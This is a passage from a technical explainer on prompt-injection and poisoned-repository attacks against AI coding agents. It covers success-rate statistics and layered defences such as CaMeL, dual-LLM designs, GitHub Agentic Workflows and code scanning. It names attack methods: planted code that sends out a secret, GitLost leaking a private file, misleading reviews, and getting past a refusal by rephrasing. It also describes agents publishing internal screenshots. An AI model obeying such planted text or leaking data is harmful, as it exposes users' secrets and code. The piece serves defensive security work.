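The rows aren't a ranking, because the tests used different attacks and gave attackers different amounts of freedom. Both companies have also released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 in November.

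### How much the developer's request matters

How dangerous a poisoned repository is can depend on what the developer asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed harmful code in the build or test files of 20 real projects. The code tried to send a planted secret to a server that the researchers controlled. The agent only has to run the code without noticing what it does. It doesn't have to obey any text, so this isn't quite prompt injection.

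The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4 and let it act without approval. The researchers tested every combination of four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of extra instructions and two ways of placing the code on 20 projects, for a total of 1,920 runs. They did not adapt the attack between runs.

To test the effect of wording, the study collected requests to coding agents from social media screenshots and grouped them by style. It then compared a plain request with three of these styles: chatty and vague, very short and indirect, and vague with typing errors. A model rewrote each request to fit the style without changing the task.

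The task made by far the largest difference. The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The agent also warned the user less often when running tests than when setting up the project, apparently because it treated test files as things to run and build files as things to check.

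Wording had a much smaller effect. The odds of a successful attack were 29% lower with very short requests than with plain ones (odds ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). Typing errors seemed to make attacks slightly more successful and warnings rarer, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Even the result for short requests is shaky. Zhu and colleagues chose the three styles because they stood out in a preliminary run on part of the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate differences, and a p-value of 0.036 is weak evidence when a study compares several styles. They also suggest that the agent explores more thoroughly and finds the harmful code, but in their case study it does less work and stops before reaching that code. The second explanation fits better, since short requests didn't lead to more warnings. If so, a developer who writes vague requests for safety would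 mostly get less testing.

Explicit security rules led to more warnings but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. The effect of the task also appeared with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, although Claude Code was more resistant overall. The low figure for bug fixes is only mildly reassuring for the online shop, because an agent that fixes a crash will normally try to run the tests too.

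### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
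|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

This is also why it matters whether a published rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts against Fable 5 succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% were instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the model would be far safer.

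Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the others. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% chance that independent attempts would have. The results for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface show a similar pattern. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, but the actual rate was still slightly below that after 200 attempts. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

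The competition shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 in each of the 37 scenarios. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that participants would succeed in about 80% of scenarios, but they succeeded in only 35%.

The formula can also underestimate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the 50th attempt than on the first. When many projects run the same model in the same workflow, an attack that works on one will probably work on others, so a company can't assume that its projects will fail independently.

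### What a clean record leaves open

An attack may sometimes succeed even if it never did in a test. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range of success rates consistent with a result. After zero successes in *n* attempts, its upper end is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), or about 43% for the five attempts in each GitInject test.

For the four models that resisted all 43 real attacks, the upper end of the confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 8%. For the 720 failed attempts in the August test of Claude Code's auto mode, it is about 0.5%. That is a strong result, but at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to new methods.

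### From a low rate to actual harm

None of these studies measured how often planted text harms real projects. Nakibly and Babo don't know whether any of the 43 attacks worked where the attacker posted it, and the other tests used simulated targets or a planted secret. Tenet's agentjacking campaign used a harmless package, though it reached real organisations. The unauthorised Cline release did reach real users, but a rate can't be estimated from one incident.

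Multiplying the frequency of hostile items (one in 3.3 million) by the chance of obedience (19%) wouldn't give a useful estimate of risk, because attackers choose their targets. The result would be negligible even for a project they had singled out. Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's workflow.

A low attack success rate is a good reason to prefer one model over another if both faced the same attacks. It can also justify letting an agent label strangers' bug reports when a maintainer can easily correct a wrong label. Most small projects will probably see no attacks for now because attackers aren't interested in them, but that could change without warning.

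A low success rate for injections doesn't justify giving a public-facing agent a credential whose theft would be a disaster. Anyone can open another issue for free, and an attacker can first practise on a private copy of the workflow. A hundred strange issues might alert the maintainers, but if the agent runs automatically, a successful one can do damage before anybody reads it.

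## Defences built into the workflow

Even a model that resists nearly every injection will occasionally follow one, and a public project can't control how often strangers try. A team can limit what a misled agent can do, so that safety doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. Sandboxes and narrow credentials provide some of these limits. The rest depend on which step of a job reads strangers' text, which step acts, and what passes between them.

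Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with real consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs. Each design gives up some usefulness for a stronger guarantee of security.

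### Separating reading from acting

An agent that sorts bug reports is the easiest to protect. The model has no tools. It reads a report and returns one label. Ordinary software checks that the label is on the project's list and then applies it. A stranger who plants instructions in the report can get it mislabelled, which a maintainer can correct in seconds.

The same approach works for a batch of error events. A separate copy of the model reads each event and returns only a severity from one to five, and ordinary software sorts the results. A forged event can get the top rating, but it can't change the other events' ratings.

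In 2023, Willison proposed a more flexible version, the "dual LLM" design. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, while a privileged model has the tools but never receives the text. If the job is to post a summary, the privileged model refers to the summary by a placeholder name, and ordinary software inserts the actual words.

The separation fails if the privileged model reads free text that the quarantined one wrote. In Mikhalev's test, even models that rarely followed the planted note copied it into their summaries. Limiting the quarantined model's output to numbers, labels or paths of existing files makes it far harder for an attacker to pass instructions through.

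Coding agents lose more from this restriction than triage agents do. For an agent that uses other people's software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model reduce the software's documentation to a bare description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent then loses the explanations and examples, which are often the most useful part. In the online shop's case, a quarantined model could return only the error type, file and line number. The repair agent would never see forged advice in the error message, but it also wouldn't see what the customer typed, and an odd character in an address may have caused the crash.

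### Planning before reading

An agent can also commit to its steps before it reads anything untrusted. An agent asked to fix a checkout crash might plan to fetch the error event, edit the code, run the tests and open a pull request. The harness then permits only those steps, so text in the event can't add a step that installs a package or posts to a public issue.

It can still influence what happens within a step. If the plan includes editing the code, a forged diagnosis can lead to a bad edit. The larger problem is that the agent can seldom plan a whole repair in advance, because it doesn't know which file to open until it has read the stack trace, and a failed test often changes what it should do next.

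*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) tests this design on agents that operate a graphical interface. A planner wrote out every step, with branches for different situations, before the agent saw the screen. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. Attackers could still send the agent down a harmful branch by making the screen look like the situation that triggers it. A repair plan with the step "if a package is missing, install it" would have the same weakness, since a forged error can report a missing package.

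### Tracking where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that combines planning with a record of where each piece of data came from. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before reading any untrusted data. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, a quarantined model extracts it.

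A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy could allow text from a private repository to appear in that repository's pull requests but not in a public comment. In the GitLost attack, an agent published a private file. That rule would have stopped the attack no matter how the attacker had worded the issue.

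On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is small, but AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking work, where a request often determines the steps. Somebody also has to write the policies, and approval fatigue will return if users have to keep approving exceptions to a strict policy. CaMeL also doesn't stop planted text from making a summary false.

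With tracking, a fix based on an outsider's error report would inherit the "untrusted" label, and so would the pull request that contains it. If the policy blocked untrusted changes, the agent could never submit such fixes. If it allowed them, the shop would be relying on review again. Tracking is therefore better at preventing leaks of private data than at blocking bad code.

### Meta's Rule of Two

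Teams can use Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) to decide quickly whether an agent needs such measures. The rule allows an unsupervised session to have at most two of three risky properties. An agent that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check, unless it can drop one by starting a new session.

A diagram in Meta's original post marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. Willison objected that this combination can do harm even without access to private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". An agent could do such harm by removing a security check from an open-source shop.

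Starting a new session helps only if the attacker's text does not carry over into it. If one session reads a forged error and then writes to a branch, the next session to open that branch is reading untrusted input, even though the input appears to come from a colleague's agent.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the job

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a widely available product, are built on this separation. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read, write and communicate where it shouldn't, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how the product contains the agent.

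A team writes its instructions in plain language, and a compiler turns them into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. In strict mode, the compiler rejects both write permissions for the agent and network rules that allow a whole family of addresses. When an event arrives, the workflow checks the role of whoever triggered it and cleans up the text before the agent starts.

The agent runs in a container with a read-only token. A firewall sends its web traffic through a proxy with an allowlist. The key for calling the model stays in another container, and a gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. A hijacked agent therefore has no key to steal. However, GitHub warns that hostile code in the agent's container may still be able to use the proxy that holds the model key. An attacker could presumably use this access to run up model charges.

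The agent records requests to post comments or open pull requests, and cannot do either itself. After the agent stops, ordinary software checks the requests against the team's limits. A team might permit comments but not new issues, or at most three pull requests per run. The software can also remove secrets and links to unapproved sites.

A separate job then has a model examine the requests and any code changes for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the workflow applies nothing if the model finds a threat or the check hits an error. Other jobs, each with the write permission it needs, carry out the requests only after the check finds no threats.

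The detection model is the least reliable part. By default it is the same model that ran the agent, so it may well have the same blind spots. It also reads the agent's output and the original prompt, either of which can contain the attacker's text. Teams can add conventional scanners to the detection job or turn detection off. The documented protections cover the standard design, and GitHub says custom steps and integrations need a separate review.

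### Filtering by author

The gateway also applies a simple form of source tracking, which GitHub calls integrity filtering. It gives each issue, comment or pull request a trust level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has merged it, and withholds the whole item from the agent if that level is below the workflow's minimum. CaMeL, by contrast, lets untrusted data in and restricts its use.

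In public repositories, the default minimum level admits text from owners, members and collaborators, along with merged changes. Maintainers can raise an outsider's issue to that level by adding a label the team has chosen for this. This is a sensible way to approve bug reports one at a time, provided maintainers read them. However, an issue's author can usually edit it later, so something should check that the text hasn't changed since the maintainer approved it. An optional feature also counts a maintainer's thumbs-up as approval, but turning it on seems unwise because many people use a thumbs-up just to thank someone for a report.

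The filter is off by default in private repositories, where GitHub gives every item the "approved" level. If the shop's monitoring service files crash reports as issues in a private repository, a stranger's forged error would count as approved text even with the filter on.

### What GitLost got past

The workflow in GitLost had one plain configuration mistake, which was that it could read a private repository. The workflow file that Levi published requested read access only to its own repository, so this access came from a separate, broader token, which GitHub lets teams store for the agent's GitHub tools. Developers commenting on the test issue correctly said that the researchers had chosen to grant this access, and argued that the documentation advises against it.

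The attack also exposed a gap in the design. The harm was in the text of a comment that the workflow was allowed to post. The software filters look for known secrets and unapproved links, so they could miss text from an ordinary README, which may contain neither.

That left the judgement to models. The researchers overcame an initial refusal by rephrasing, and Expert Insights attributes that refusal to the agent's own model. The detection job runs by default whenever a workflow stages its outputs, and the published settings don't turn it off. It presumably ran and approved the comment, although Levi mentions only "guardrails".

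The author filter may not help in such a case even when it is on, because it acts on what the agent fetches through GitHub's tools and apparently not on issue text that the workflow itself puts into the prompt.

A rule about where data can be sent would address the leak more directly. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged six days after the disclosure, refers to restrictions on data flowing from private repositories to public places and lets teams opt out of them. It doesn't mention GitLost. If the restrictions work as their name suggests, they would apply one of CaMeL's most useful policies without the rest of CaMeL.

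### How well simple countermeasures worked

Isbarov and colleagues tested simpler defences that a team can add to an existing review job. They used the nine GitInject attacks that arrive by pull request and five harmless review tasks, such as finding a gap in a project's tests or spotting outdated documentation. They ran each attack and each task five times under every defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless reviews that worked | Attacks that survived |
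|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All |
| Not storing the checkout credential | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four misleading reviews, theft of Google's API key, running up the bill |
| Limiting the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four misleading reviews, running up the bill |
| Removing Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Both attacks in pull request text, running up the bill |
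| These three measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One misleading review, running up the bill |
| Author filter alone | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None in this test |
| All four measures | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None in this test |
| Advice only, with no power to merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All, though the agent couldn't merge |

Not storing the checkout credential was the only measure that had no downside in the test. It doesn't protect keys kept elsewhere on the runner, so the attack that stole Google's key still worked. Limiting the agent's tools blocked that attack too, but it broke a harmless review that needed a shell.

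Neither measure stopped any of the four misleading reviews. Removing Markdown files stopped the versions that relied on CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. One version still worked against all three measures because its instructions were in the pull request's description. The attack that increases the bill also still worked, because it requires only that the model run. A size limit applied before the model runs would reduce the cost, but would also reject some large, legitimate pull requests.

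A filter for Markdown wouldn't remove custom commands that Gemini CLI can load from another type of file, or the custom tools written as code that Anthropic's GitHub integration supports. Isbarov and colleagues tested only Markdown, so they didn't establish whether these could carry an attack.

The author filter scored perfectly because all nine attacks came from outsiders, and the filter refuses to run the agent for outsiders. The test did not include attacks that the filter can't stop, such as a hostile instruction file that has already been merged or a trusted contributor's account that an attacker has taken over. The filter restricts little at a company whose employees write all the code, but an open-source project that wanted an agent to handle outside contributions would lose most of the reason for having one.

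In this test, the author filter alone did better than the full combination, because it stopped the same attacks and broke one fewer review. The other measures are still worth keeping because they limit the damage when hostile text comes from an approved account, a case the test didn't include.

### Text filters and warnings in the prompt

Filters that change the form of a text help a little. GitHub's Agentic Workflows turn hidden HTML comments into visible text, remove links to unapproved sites and replace lookalike characters. This makes some tricks harder to hide from a person, but the model still receives the instructions, and the request in GitLost was ordinary visible English. The product also cuts off text at half a megabyte, but that wouldn't stop the attack that ran up the bill, because its description was only about 65,000 characters long.

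Filtering for hostile meaning is harder. Nakibly and Babo got mostly false alarms when they searched for suspicious phrases, and an attacker can reword anything that a filter catches. Another approach is to mark untrusted text in the prompt and warn the model not to obey it. Hines and colleagues (2024) reported that their version, "spotlighting", cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%.

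Low attack success rates rarely hold up against an attacker who knows about the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting and several filters. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They write that instructions in a prompt can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and recommend enforcing a user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, so that records the user isn't allowed to see never enter the prompt. A filter or warning is worth adding if it takes little work to add, because it will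 stop simple attacks, but a team shouldn't give an agent a credential with broader access because of it.

### Scanning the proposed code

Scanners examine what the agent produced instead of what it read. GitHub extended the checks it already ran on Copilot's code to code from other companies' agents (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, searches the change for common flaws. GitHub also checks new packages against a database of known problems and looks for passwords and keys. The agent then tries to fix any problems found before it finishes the pull request.

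GitHub credits the checks with preventing hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. That figure doesn't show how many flaws the checks missed, and most of what they caught was probably accidental mistakes by agents. The checks should catch a key pasted into a source file or a package with a published flaw, but a package that an attacker has only just uploaded won't be in the database yet.

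A missing permission check is even harder to detect, because whether a customer may view a particular order depends on the shop's own rules. By contrast, CodeQL can often recognise customer input flowing into a database command, because that pattern is dangerous in nearly any program.

A model might do better at this, since it can compare the change with its stated purpose. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in July of a feature that adds a model's findings to those from CodeQL. Customers need a Copilot licence and pay for each run. But a reviewing model also reads the comments in the code, and the misleading reviews in GitInject show that text in a pull request can make a model miss a real flaw, so a clean result shouldn't replace a person's review.

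CodeQL 2.26.0 also added a check for prompt injection, according to GitHub's July 2026 announcement. The check looks for a weakness in JavaScript and TypeScript programs that lets outside text into a model's standing instructions. It could help a company that is writing its own agent, but it doesn't detect whether an issue given to a coding agent is hostile.

### Reviewing the pull request

A human reviewer can notice things that don't fit the task, such as a crash fix that adds a package or changes who may view an order. How well reviewers do this depends on what they are looking for. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 participants review code containing a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, and a checklist added no significant benefit. A maintainer who reads an agent's pull request only to see whether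 it fixes the crash is therefore likely to miss a planted flaw. A standing request to review agents' changes for security takes almost no effort.

Reviewing a pull request can't undo what happened before it was opened. If a hostile package sent the shop's cloud key to an attacker while the tests ran, the shop has to replace the key even if it rejects the change. On a public project, the pull request itself can expose secrets to anyone who reads it.

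Coding agents can expose internal data without any attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that the company found more than 13,000 internal images, from over 300 organisations, that coding agents had published on GitHub. Developers had asked the agents to attach screenshots when submitting work for review, and the agents made the images public before a reviewer could object.

A project can move the human decision earlier by requiring a maintainer to approve each outsider's job before it starts. A refused job never runs, so it can't leak anything. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that approval doesn't clean the text or restrict the agent, so the agent is as exposed as before once a job is approved. The maintainer therefore has to check for hostile instructions before approving the job, as well as for bad code later.

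### The forged error, layer by layer

In the earlier example, an attacker sends the shop a forged error with advice to install a malicious package. The shop could set up the job so that the attack has to get past several independent limits.

| Layer | Harm it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model without tools reads the event and returns only the error type, file and line | The forged advice reaches an agent that can run commands | The agent works on a crash that never happened |
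| The repair agent runs in a container with no secrets and no general internet access | Theft of keys; download of the attacker's package | The agent writes bad code |
| Its token can only read the shop's repository | Copying other private projects; changing code directly | The agent can read all of the shop's code |
| A separate job can open one pull request in that repository and do nothing else | Posting private data in public; merging the change | The pull request contains a harmful change |
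| Scanners check the change | Adding packages with known problems; exposing recognisable keys | A new malicious package or a missing permission check gets through |
| CI jobs on the change have no secrets until a person approves them | The new code steals the keys for the live shop | The person approves without looking |
| Someone other than the requester reviews the change for security | Merging an unexplained package or a weakened check | The reviewer misses it |

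If the shop finds that the repair agent needs the full error message after all, it loses the protection in the top row. The container and the narrow token still work because neither depends on what the agent has read, so the shop would mainly face a higher risk of a bad fix.

A forged error that gets the agent to remove the check on who may view an order could pass every layer except the last, human review. The change needs no package, secret or internet connection, and may be only a line or two long. The shop can help the reviewer by writing a test in which one customer tries to open another's order, and keeping it in a folder that the pull request job won't change. The agent's fix would then fail in CI before anyone had to spot the missing line.
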